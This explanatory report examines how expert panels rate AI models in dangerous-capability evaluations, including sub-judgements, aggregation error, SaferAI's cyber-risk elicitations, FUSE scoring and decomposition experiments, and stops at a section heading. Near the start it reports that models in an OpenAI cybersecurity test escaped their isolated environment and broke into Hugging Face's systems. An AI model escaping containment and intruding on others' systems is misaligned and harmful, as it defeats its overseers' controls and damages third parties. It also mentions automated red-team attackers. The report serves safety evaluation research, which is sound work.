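# Asking experts for intermediate judgements in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

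## What is a sub-judgement in a dangerous-capability evaluation?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons are common subjects. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the aim as assessing whether a system is approaching, or has passed, a capability threshold that unlocks severe harm. Evaluators assess this with proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful activity itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results, describes such tests as a key component of AI companies' own safety policies, of voluntary commitments to the White House and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

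A model can have an impressive skill without being dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares an actor's existing resources to a ladder, to which a model adds rungs, and the point at which a harm becomes feasible to a gate. A well-equipped laboratory may need only one more rung, while a novice may still be far below the gate after the model has added several, because a model can explain an experiment without supplying the materials for it. Sometimes the actor is the model itself. CSIS recounts that in July 2026, models in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. More often the actor is a person, and evaluators have to specify which person before they can judge the danger.

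The answer informs a decision about release and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model, applies two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known kind of weapon. It passes the higher one if it can replace the scarce specialists a team would need to develop a new kind. Anthropic treated the model as past the first threshold but not the second, and applied matching protections, including classifiers that screen requests and controls against theft of the model. It also restricted some biological research capabilities because of the model's general strength in the field, so the safeguards did not depend only on the threshold answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports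 the same two answers and the same expanded biological safeguards.

### Why experts do the rating

Some evaluation questions have a ground truth, meaning an independently established answer against which anyone can check a rating. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one example, OpenAI's Bio-Probe test, which draws on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model estimates the probability that an experiment supports a hypothesis. The academics already know the results, which serve as the ground truth, so scoring the model's estimates takes only arithmetic.

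No answer key exists for the question "could this model help a novice do serious damage?", because nobody can stage the attack to find out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists hidden ground truth and the ethical bar on live trials among the special difficulties of studying malicious tasks. Automatic grading does not solve the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that the grader for one of its biology tests may reject valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work.

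Experiments with people only partly replace expert judgement. A human uplift study compares how well participants do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as a search engine. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report a study they ran at Amazon. Participants wrote plans that no one could be allowed to carry out, so experts graded the plans instead. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that such raters have biases and gaps in their knowledge, and that someone who only reads a model's output does not see what a determined user would do with it.

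### Three auditors and one verdict

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model gives a novice meaningful uplift in a cyberattack. Uplift is how much using the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. If 10 novices in 100 would succeed with ordinary tools and 30 in 100 with the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, which here would be 3, and treat a rise from zero as a warning sign in itself, because the model has made an impossible task possible.

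The developer recruits a panel of three auditors, experts who rate a model or its outputs. Each reads the same record of the model's help and gives a verdict, the final yes-or-no answer to the audit question of whether the model gives a novice meaningful uplift. This example assumes that a novice with only a search engine would fail, which settles the comparison with existing tools. The verdict is then "yes" only if two premises hold: the model's help is correct, and a novice could follow it through without an expert at hand. A sub-judgement is an auditor's answer on either premise, reported separately from the verdict.

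| | Is the help correct? | Could a novice act on it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Auditor 3 | No | Yes | No |

A developer who collects only the last column sees that two of the three auditors voted against uplift. But the first two columns show that two of the three think the help is correct, and two of the three think a novice could use it. Auditors 2 and 3 both voted against uplift even though they disagree on every sub-judgement.

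The same problem arises with real panels. Anthropic reports that, of the chemists who tested Claude Mythos 5.1, two found its help comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it zero, the lowest score, meaning nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. A rater could give that zero because the help was wrong, or because it was right but already public, and someone who sees only the score can't tell which. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (2018), a mathematical treatment of forecasting, assumes the same limitation, in that whoever combines the experts' forecasts can't see the evidence behind them.

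To turn three answers into one, the developer needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that combines experts' reports into a single result, such as majority voting or averaging. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more fully than usual, as a list of questions together with a function that converts the answers into a number. This definition usefully treats the choice of questions as part of the method, so a developer who asks experts only for verdicts has already made a choice about aggregation.

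### Independent and shared error

Squared error is the usual measure of whether a panel does better with one set of questions than with another. It is the difference between the estimate and the truth, multiplied by itself, so large misses weigh much more than small ones. Frongillo and colleagues use its expected value, which is the average over all the ways the facts and the experts' information might have turned out.

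For the second premise of the example, suppose the developer asks the auditors how many novices in 100 could act on the model's help, and counts the premise as true if the number is 25 or more. Suppose also that the true number is 30, and that Auditors 1, 2 and 3 estimate 30, 15 and 45 respectively. Their squared errors are 0, 225 and 225, which average 150. The mean of the three estimates is 30, so the panel's squared error is zero, because Auditor 2's underestimate and Auditor 3's overestimate are the same size and cancel.

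Now suppose that all three also overlook how readily a novice who gets stuck will ask the model again, and that this lowers every estimate by 15. The reports become 15, 0 and 30. Their mean is 15, which is below the line of 25, so the panel reports that novices could not use the help. The three individual squared errors (225, 900 and 0) average 375, and the panel's squared error is 225. Averaging still reduces the squared error by 150, as before, but it does not remove the error that all three share.

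In general, if all the auditors share an error *b*, and each also makes an independent error with mean zero and variance *s*², then a single auditor's expected squared error is *b*² + *s*², and that of the mean of *n* auditors is *b*² + *s*²/*n*. Averaging three auditors cuts the second term to a third, and averaging thirty cuts it to a thirtieth, but the first term stays the same. The individual errors in the example above cancelled exactly only because the numbers were chosen for convenience. Averaging also can't supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has.

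Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, prove that without some assumption about how the experts' information is related, no method of combining their judgements can guarantee a worthwhile improvement over trusting an expert picked at random. Averaging does improve substantially on a random expert if, roughly, each further expert's information adds less than the last.

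Shared error is easy to miss because a panel that makes it may still agree closely. A comparison in *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how large such an error could be. Three human experts and a language model rated the same material. The experts agreed closely with one another, and the model ranked the items in broadly the same order, but it scored them 23.8 points higher on one 100-point scale and 18.4 points higher on another. If the experts were right, averaging the model's scores over many runs would leave most of that gap, and if they were wrong, their close agreement concealed the error. *FUSE* uses the model's scores to rank AI systems and does not treat them as measures of absolute risk, which seems sensible.

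Squared error penalises an estimate that is 15 too low as much as one that is 15 too high, but Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in safety work, overlooking a dangerous model is much worse than raising a false alarm. A panel can aim for accurate estimates and still set a low threshold for action.

Sub-judgements might reduce either sort of error. From the verdicts alone, the developer in the example would not know what to correct. If the premises were in separate columns, she could see that the verdicts depend on what novices can do, run a harmless trial with real novices, and correct all three auditors at once.

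### Four kinds of sub-judgement

The simplest sub-judgement is the criterion score, a rating of one quality of the thing under review. Auditor 1 might give the model's help 8 out of 10 for correctness and 4 out of 10 for completeness. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts scored each element of a plan for accuracy and completeness. Criterion scores are easy to collect and show where a model is weak, but someone still has to decide whether an 8 and a 4 amount to meaningful uplift, and whether excellent completeness could ever make up for help that is wrong. In the running example it could not, because both premises must hold.

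A conditional step is the probability of one step in a chain, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Auditor 1 might put the chance that the help is correct at 0.9, and the chance that a randomly chosen novice could act on it, given that it is correct, at 0.3. The chance of both is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If she forgets the condition and lowers her second answer to 0.27 because the help might be wrong, she counts the same doubt twice and the product falls to about 0.24. Over a chain of eight or ten steps, such slips could make a real danger look negligible. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly breaks a risk into parameters and has each expert estimate every parameter alone, with a written rationale, before the group talks.

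Unlike the first two kinds of sub-judgement, which divide the problem, reasoning stages divide the auditor's thinking into what she observed, what she took it to mean, and what she concluded. Auditor 2 noticed that the model's explanation skips something a beginner would need. She thought a novice would stall there, and concluded that the uplift was not meaningful. Auditor 1 noticed the same gap but thought a novice would simply ask about it and carry on. Discussing how novices behave might therefore settle their disagreement. If Auditor 1 had missed the gap, the remedy would have been to show it to her. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) aims to encode experts' reasoning in written standards that automated judges can apply. Its first trial evaluates how AI systems report the news rather than their dangerous capabilities.

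The fourth kind, the belief query, is a sub-judgement only in a loose sense, because it is about another expert rather than the model. The developer might ask Auditor 1 what number Auditor 2 will give for the novices. All three auditors read the same record, but each also has experience that the others lack. An auditor predicting a colleague's answer relies on the shared record, because she can't see what the colleague's own experience adds. In one mathematical example from Frongillo and colleagues, a single such question reveals exactly what all the experts share, and the organiser can then work out what each of them knows alone. The example assumes ideal reasoners who know how the information is distributed among them, and no panel of auditors meets that standard.

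These kinds of sub-judgement overlap in practice. The question "Is the help correct?" can produce either a criterion score, if experts answer with a mark out of ten, or the first step of a chain, if they answer with a probability. In the Amazon study, experts gave both types of answer about the same plans and also estimated the probability that the whole chain would succeed.

Whether a panel should ask for sub-judgements depends on two questions. The first is whether they improve the combined rating, meaning that the panel's squared error is lower than if the same auditors had given verdicts alone. They may not, because extra questions take time from a few busy people and every answer adds some error of its own. Direct tests on dangerous-capability panels appear to be scarce, so much of the evidence has to come from other professions and from mathematical models.

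The other question is whether an organiser can obtain the sub-judgements separately and truthfully. Sub-judgements are separate if each rests on its own evidence rather than on the verdict the auditor already favours, which this report calls separability. An auditor who made up her mind on the first page may lower her rating for correctness to match, and the developer then gets one opinion repeated several times. Sub-judgements are truthful if she reports what she believes, even if she works for the company whose release date depends on the answer. Paying for accuracy could encourage truthful reporting where the facts eventually become known, but for most questions that reach such a panel, they do not.

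## What do current evaluations ask their experts, and can the answers be checked?

FUSE, Jin and colleagues' framework for comparing dangerous capabilities across language models, relies on criterion scores, almost all of which are assigned by a language model, GPT-4o-mini. To check its scores, the researchers recruited three experts in chemical and biological safety to score the same 100 items independently. The experts did not know which model had produced an item or what score GPT-4o-mini had given it.

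Fifty of the items were conversations in which an automated attacker pressed a model for dangerous help over five rounds, and a high score meant that the model had resisted well. The other fifty were answers from models that had complied with a risky request, and a high score meant more harmful content. The experts gave every item four sub-scores of up to 25 points each, which the researchers added to get a total out of 100. For the answers, the sub-scores covered completeness, how easily someone could put the content into practice, how easily they could get the resources, and innovation (how far the content goes beyond what is already public). The experts also gave each item a verdict, so the study has both sub-scores and verdicts for the same items.

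Adding up the scores is a debatable way to judge how dangerous an answer is. An answer that scores 25 on three criteria and zero on resources gets 75 points, even though nobody could obtain what they need to act on it. That is more than the 72 points for an answer that scores 18 on all four criteria.

The experts agreed closely. Jin and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.91 for the conversations and 0.85 for the answers. This measure is 1 when raters agree on every item's score and falls towards 0 as differences between raters outweigh differences between items. It also depends on how varied the items are. Almost anyone can tell a firm refusal from full compliance, so raters agree more easily on a varied set than on a handful of models that are all near the same threshold.

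The experts disagreed most about the innovation sub-score. This sub-score comes closest to the idea of uplift, because help that is already public adds little to what a search engine provides. Two experts each gave an average of just over 4 points out of 25 for innovation, and the third gave 9.8. The reliability of the three experts' average was 0.71 for innovation, compared with 0.77 to 0.94 for the other three sub-scores. A developer who saw only the totals would have had no reason to suspect this disagreement.

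One expert also scored consistently lower than the other two, by about 11 points on the conversations and 9 on the answers. Jin and colleagues call this expert stricter, but a low score means a weak defence in a conversation and mild content in an answer, so the expert seemed more worried than the others about the conversations and less worried about the answers. A general tendency to give low scores explains this better than an unusual view of the danger. The expert scored in steps of five and never gave an answer more than 20 on any sub-score. When the researchers rescaled those scores to cover the full range, the intraclass correlation for the answers rose from 0.85 to 0.91. They kept the original scores in their main results, which seems right, since nobody had established that this expert's 20 meant the same as a colleague's 25.

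GPT-4o-mini scored the conversations 23.8 points higher than the experts on average, and the answers 18.4 points higher. The researchers could not correct its scores by subtracting these averages, because the gap varied. On conversations that most of the experts considered safe, the median gap was 3.5 points, and on those they considered unsafe it was 46. GPT-4o-mini therefore inflated its scores most for the models that had failed worst. On the answers, by contrast, the gap was larger for those the experts considered safe. GPT-4o-mini overrated the harm in these by a median of about 32 points, but came within about 2 points of the experts on the unsafe ones.

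### One step of a cyberattack

SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, asked its experts to estimate a conditional probability instead. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study based on a scenario in which a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large company, gets into its systems, installs malware and steals data or money. The scenario has six components. Three are quantities: how many groups would try, how often each would try in a year, and how much damage a successful attack would do. The other three are probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The experts estimated only one of the six, the probability that the group successfully develops and deploys its malware.

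The organisers wanted to know how that probability depends on the ability of the criminals' model. They measured ability with Cybench, a set of 40 exercises in which a contestant has to analyse or break a prepared piece of software. Cybench records how long the fastest human team needed for each exercise, a rough measure of its difficulty. The organisers picked five exercises with fastest times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed if it were the hardest exercise their model could solve. Professional forecasters had already put the probability without any model at 25%, and the experts started from that baseline.

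The pilot followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer alone, learn what the others answered and then answer again. Each expert had seven and a half minutes to read about an exercise and write down an estimate with a short reason. The group then discussed the estimates for five minutes, and everyone had two and a half minutes to revise. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. Experts don't have to agree, and the organisers combine the final estimates mathematically.

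The organisers invited twenty experts, and seven answered every question. The organisers also excluded two experts' answers, because conversations after the workshop confirmed that these experts had misread what they were estimating. From the remaining answers, the organisers concluded that the models of the time raised the probability of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve every task in Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

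That last range is wide largely because two discussion groups disagreed. The published estimates for the fourth exercise, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, were as follows.

| Expert | Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that such exercises are tidy, isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many messy problems at once. They also thought that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. The question had fixed what the model could do, so the groups disagreed at this report's second reasoning stage, about what that ability means in practice. The written reasons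 and recorded discussion show this, but a yes-or-no verdict on uplift would not have.

Discussion seems to have brought estimates closer together within each group. In Group A, the gap between the highest and lowest estimate fell from 20 points to 5. The two groups' estimates already differed before they discussed this exercise, but by then the members of each group had been talking to each other for most of the workshop. The organisers had put colleagues from the same organisation into different groups and mixed the public and private sectors in both, so the experts' employers are unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, though with five people it could still be due to chance.

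In the easiest exercise, one expert in Group B first wrote 75%, while everyone else wrote between 25% and 35%. After five minutes of discussion, the expert changed this to 30%. The expert left no written reason, so we can't tell from the revised number whether colleagues corrected a misreading or talked the expert out of a minority opinion.

Some of the confusion was avoidable. Participants asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether "can solve" meant once or every time. Some participants felt pressure to raise their estimate with each exercise, because the exercises came in order of difficulty. The pilot is better evidence of how experts misunderstand a question than of how dangerous any model was.

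The pilot's estimates for "current" models are also out of date. In early 2025, the best models reliably solved exercises that had taken human teams up to about half an hour, but few that had taken longer. By late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve more than half of the 40 exercises. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure as 55% in one place and 60% in another, up from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the exercises when it had repeated attempts. The relevant estimate is now the pilot's range of 40% to 65%, which the experts gave for a model that was then hypothetical.

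### From one step to a whole scenario

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published in December 2025, sets out SaferAI's fuller method in six steps: choose the scenarios, break each one into parts, estimate the risk without AI, choose a measure of AI ability, ask experts how that ability changes each part, and combine the results. To fix some of the pilot's faults, the method counts a model as able to solve an exercise only if it succeeds more than nine times in ten, and has skilled forecasters question the experts' reasoning during the discussion.

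For every part, an expert gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the true value lies within that range. She might guess 40%, with a range of 30% to 60%, and be 80% confident in the range. She chooses the range herself and then states her confidence in it, which is supposed to reduce overconfidence. As in the pilot, she does this twice, before and after discussion.

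The SaferAI researchers see reasons both for and against splitting a question more finely. An expert who has to estimate something broad must keep several factors in mind at once, which the researchers expect to reduce accuracy. A narrow question is easier to answer and easier to match with a test of one particular skill. But experts often know how something usually turns out without knowing every way it can happen. For example, an expert can use the record of past attacks to estimate whether a government's hackers would get into a certain kind of network. If the organisers ask about each route separately, they have to list the routes and will miss some.

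Splitting a question can also lead to combining answers that don't belong together. Suppose one auditor estimates the chance of getting in by imagining a stolen password, and another estimates the chance of staying hidden by imagining a flaw in the company's website. Each answer may be sensible, but their product describes an attack that neither auditor had in mind. SaferAI therefore stops splitting when listing the sub-parts would introduce more error than it removes, typically because good data exist on the overall outcome. These arguments come from experience building such models, and the researchers did not test them by giving some experts the broad question and others the narrow ones.

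Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, but because of the workload, human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, a ransomware attack on a small company. That scenario has ten parts, and each part needs an estimate for five levels of AI ability, so an expert must give 50 sets of numbers with reasons, then repeat the process after the discussion. SaferAI estimates that each scenario takes up to a month of part-time work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. To save effort, the experts did not estimate the effect of AI on steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without it.

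Recording so many sub-judgements let the researchers see apparent mistakes that a single verdict would have hidden. One expert, asked how much AI would raise a quantity, gave a number one third of the starting value. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability, as if success on the hardest exercises were no more informative about a model than success on the easiest. Either answer might have been a considered opinion, but an organiser who can see the numbers can ask the expert to explain them.

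The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a quantity has no fixed upper limit. The differences still matter, because two panels that agree on most inputs can reach very different estimates of the total risk. When the researchers put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, its estimate of the total risk could be less than a tenth of the human estimate.

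Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the others' disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with a mean of 0.38. The researchers suggest that experts with low correlations may be misjudging their own uncertainty. But the test measures how much experts defer to the group, and an expert who knows something the others don't would have good reason to score low. Murray and colleagues also point out that the experts might all be far from the truth, and they advise against using the study's exact figures for decisions.

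### Can discussion produce agreement worth having?

One worry about the pilot's two groups is that people who talk together end up sharing a view that a different group would not have reached. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, has a good way to test for this, though it studies research proposals rather than dangerous capabilities. It aims to measure how well language models judge ideas for AI safety research. That required human judgements to compare the models with, and experienced researchers disagreed a great deal.

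Four researchers read each group of proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They scored every proposal from 1 to 5 on its high-level idea, its approach and its overall merit, and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. If two researchers had merely persuaded each other, they would have agreed more with each other but not with the other pair.

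Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time, counting only judgements they called strongly confident. The 15-point gain therefore reflects both the discussion and the restriction to confident judgements. Transcripts suggest that discussion helped partly because some disagreements came from a researcher misreading a proposal the first time, much as two of SaferAI's experts had misread their question. Other disagreements were real differences of opinion about whether a technique would work.

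The final benchmark has an estimated agreement of 77%, after Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose overall scores differed by at least two points on the five-point scale. A more conventional measure gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of those pairs. Filtering is reasonable for a benchmark, because a test of judgement needs questions with fairly clear answers. But auditors can't exclude a new AI model just because it is a close call, and a developer most needs a panel for close calls. Low confidence could still be useful in those cases, as a sign that the developer should run more tests before deciding.

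TASTE does not show whether scoring idea and approach separately improved the result, because the benchmark uses only the overall score. Its useful lessons for a capability panel are about procedure. Auditors should write down their answers before discussing them, and the organiser should keep at least two groups apart to tell whether discussion increases agreement with people outside the group or only within it.

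### What a published evaluation should disclose

Two of the three chemists who judged Claude Mythos 5.1 were impressed, and the third gave it zero. An average of their scores would not reflect any of their opinions, so a report needs more than scores. A sentence from the third chemist explaining the zero would help a reader more than any measure of agreement.

SaferAI's pilot was small, but it is a good model for disclosure. Its organisers published each expert's estimates from before and after discussion, the experts' written reasons, and how many people they excluded and why. Jin and colleagues usefully report how far the experts agreed on a particular sub-score as well as on the total. A report written to McCaslin and colleagues' standard could include all of these details without revealing anything dangerous.

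Experts have scored separate criteria since at least the first large biology studies, which are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models of the GPT-4 generation. In January 2024, OpenAI published a study in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about making a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. Graders scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation, among other things. With GPT-4, average accuracy was higher by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The same month, the research organisation RAND reported that experts had found no significant difference in viability between attack plans that teams wrote with a language model and without one. Nobody in either study could check the graders' scores against what would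 have happened if someone had tried to carry out the work.

### Agreement and ground truth

Experts can agree closely and still share an error. After discussion, the members of SaferAI's Group A were within 5 points of one another on the fourth exercise, with a mean of 58%, while both members of Group B said 33%. The two groups' means were 25 points apart, so at least one was more than 12 points from the true probability.

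Measuring accuracy requires ground truth. The closest thing to ground truth on whether a model helps novices is a randomised uplift trial, a human uplift study that randomly assigns who works with the model. Hong and colleagues published one in February 2026. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. About 5% of those with the models completed the core series, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those with the models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences were not significant either.

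A result like this could be used to check sub-judgements as well as verdicts. Too few people finished the whole series for the overall result to be likely to show a modest benefit, but the separate tasks gave several outcomes to compare with an auditor's estimates. Auditors would have to record their judgements before seeing the results. The SaferAI researchers hope to register predictions in advance for uplift trials in cybersecurity, which they think may be the least noisy ground truth available, but they had not done so when they published their method.

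Trials have limits too. They use harmless tasks instead of the real ones, and ordinary volunteers instead of people determined to do damage. They are also slow. More than half a year passed between the start of Hong and colleagues' trial and its publication, and by then developers had released stronger models. A trial may therefore be more useful for deciding which auditors to trust than for judging whether the newest model is safe.

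Forecasts take less work to check when later events can show whether they were right. For example, SaferAI's risk models predict that criminal groups will each carry out many more ransomware attacks of a certain kind once AI can solve everything in BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities. Security companies that track such attacks should be able to see an increase of that size. But attackers' tools and the AI models will have changed in other ways by then, so it will be difficult to attribute the increase to one level of AI ability.

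A forecast of a model's next benchmark score avoids that difficulty, since anyone can look up the answer, but it tests the wrong part of an auditor's knowledge. Groups A and B could have agreed on what next year's model would score on Cybench and still have disagreed about what that score meant for a criminal. OpenAI's Bio-Probe test, which uses unpublished experimental results, would have a similar limit if human auditors took it. It would show who understands biology, which is only part of understanding what a novice could do with a model's help.

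A developer can also create the ground truth by training a model to have a particular harmless skill, or to conceal one, and seeing whether auditors who don't know about it find out. This would test the auditors' observation, the first of the reasoning stages, under realistic conditions, but it wouldn't test their judgement of real-world consequences.

SaferAI has tried something similar with numbers instead of models. The researchers asked one cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities for a scenario without AI, having secretly replaced three of them, and the reasons given for them, with false ones. The expert objected to all three. That is encouraging, but only one person was tested, and someone who objects to everything would also catch every planted error, so the test needs to count objections to the genuine numbers too. It also matters how wrong the false numbers were, because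 it is easier to notice an absurd estimate than to produce a good one.

None of the studies described here compared a panel that gave only verdicts with a panel that also gave sub-judgements. Two came close, because FUSE's experts gave both verdicts and sub-scores, and the experts in Amazon's study estimated both the steps of a plan and its overall chance of success. Researchers could use those data to check whether the sub-judgements agree with the overall judgements. They could not tell which are more accurate, because nobody knows how harmful the answers in FUSE would have been, and nobody carried out the plans in Amazon's study.

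An uplift trial would allow a proper comparison. Before the results came in, an organiser could ask a random half of the auditors to predict only how many novices will complete the whole series. The other half would predict the result of each task first and then the result of the series. The organiser would then compare the squared error of each half's average prediction for the series. A single trial gives only one outcome for the series, so either half could do better by luck. The organiser would need to repeat the exercise over many trials, which would take years at the present pace. In other professions, where the answers arrive sooner, researchers have already run experiments on splitting questions.

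## Are human experts more accurate when the question is split?

An auditor who has to estimate how many successful attacks a year criminals would carry out with the help of a new model can estimate the total directly, or she can estimate how many groups would try, how many times a year each would try, and what share of the attempts would succeed, and then multiply the three. The second method is more accurate only if the combined error in the product is smaller than the error in the direct estimate.

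Errors in a product are easier to follow on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying turns into adding and an estimate of twice the true value is exactly as wrong as an estimate of half. On that scale, the error in the total is the sum of the errors in the parts, *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃, and its variance is

Var(*e*₁) + Var(*e*₂) + Var(*e*₃) + 2 × [Cov(*e*₁, *e*₂) + Cov(*e*₁, *e*₃) + Cov(*e*₂, *e*₃)].

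The covariance of two errors is positive when someone who puts one part too high tends to put the other too high as well.

Suppose direct estimates have a standard deviation of 1.0 in natural logarithms, which puts about two thirds of them within a factor of 2.7 of the truth. The three parts are easier to estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.4 each, or a factor of about 1.5. If their errors are independent, the variance of the total error is 3 × 0.16 = 0.48 and its standard deviation is about 0.69, a factor of 2. But if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, each covariance is 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08, and the covariances add 2 × 3 × 0.08 = 0.48 to the variance. The standard deviation is then about 0.98, so the auditor gains almost no accuracy by answering three questions instead of one. The two methods are equally accurate at a correlation of about 0.54, and above that, splitting makes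 the estimate less accurate.

The more parts a question is split into, the smaller the error in each part must be for splitting to help. If the parts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, splitting into three parts is more accurate than estimating directly when each part's standard deviation is below about 0.41 times that of the direct estimate. With six parts, the limit falls to about 0.22 times.

Correlations of this size are plausible on a capability panel. In SaferAI's pilot study, one discussion group thought that few criminals know how to use a model well. An expert who believes this will lower her estimate for every step of an attack in which the criminals use the model. If she is wrong, all those estimates will be too low.

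MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, give three requirements for splitting an estimate: the total should be hard to estimate, the parts should be easier, and the errors in the parts should not be strongly positively correlated. They point out that if two parts are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

### Guessing almanac figures

The classic experiments use questions whose answers are in reference books. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the University of Pennsylvania to estimate figures such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half the students answered directly. The rest answered smaller questions, such as what percentage of people smoked and how many cigarettes a pound of tobacco makes, and the researchers calculated the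 final figure from their answers. The people who split the questions did not know the answers either.

The researchers scored each estimate by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so a score of 5 means five times too high or five times too low. In 13 comparisons across three groups of students, the median split estimate was worse only once, by a trivial margin. Splitting helped most on the questions students knew least about. One question asked how many postcards high schools had sent in for a radio station's competition. Splitting it reduced the median error from a factor of 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another, though an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 148 is still useless for most purposes. Splitting made little difference to estimates of the number of American families, which students could already guess to within a factor of 1.4.

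MacGregor and Armstrong then tested whether splitting helps only with large, unfamiliar numbers. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon and randomly assigned them to direct or split versions of ten questions. The table gives the typical factor by which people were wrong.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
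| Presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
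| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting clearly helped with four of the ten quantities (the coin, the area, the accidents and the wheat) and clearly hurt with one, the immigrants. The other five differences were not statistically significant. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting is risky for quantities that are not both large and uncertain, but that warning depends heavily on the result for immigrants. They also acknowledge that the cutoff for a large quantity is somewhat arbitrary, because a country's area has fewer digits when it is measured in a larger unit.

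The question about immigrants is still useful because we can see what went wrong. People disagreed as much about each part as about the total, so splitting had replaced one hard question with several equally hard ones. The researchers had assumed people would know one of the parts, the population of the United States, but the typical answer was wrong by a factor of almost two.

Splitting the question helped mainly by preventing very large errors. It did not make more answers nearly right. Across all the questions, 10.9% of direct estimates and 9.0% of split ones came within 10% of the truth. People who split the question were a little less overconfident, though they still expected about a third of their answers to be within 10%.

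The best evidence for capability panels comes from MacGregor and Armstrong's reanalysis of an experiment from 1988, because it compared the averages of whole groups. For six large and uncertain quantities, the average of the direct estimates was typically wrong by a factor of 99, and the average of the split estimates by a factor of 3. Averaging would have removed most of any independent error, so the people who answered directly must have shared a large error. Splitting the question removed most of it. For five quantities that were more ordinary, the direct averages were slightly better, typically wrong by a factor of 1.8, compared with 2.3 for the split averages.

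In all these experiments, people judged the parts and the researchers combined those judgements by formula. Nobody judged the parts and then gave their own total, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from splitting the question and how much came from using a formula.

### Leaving the combination to a formula

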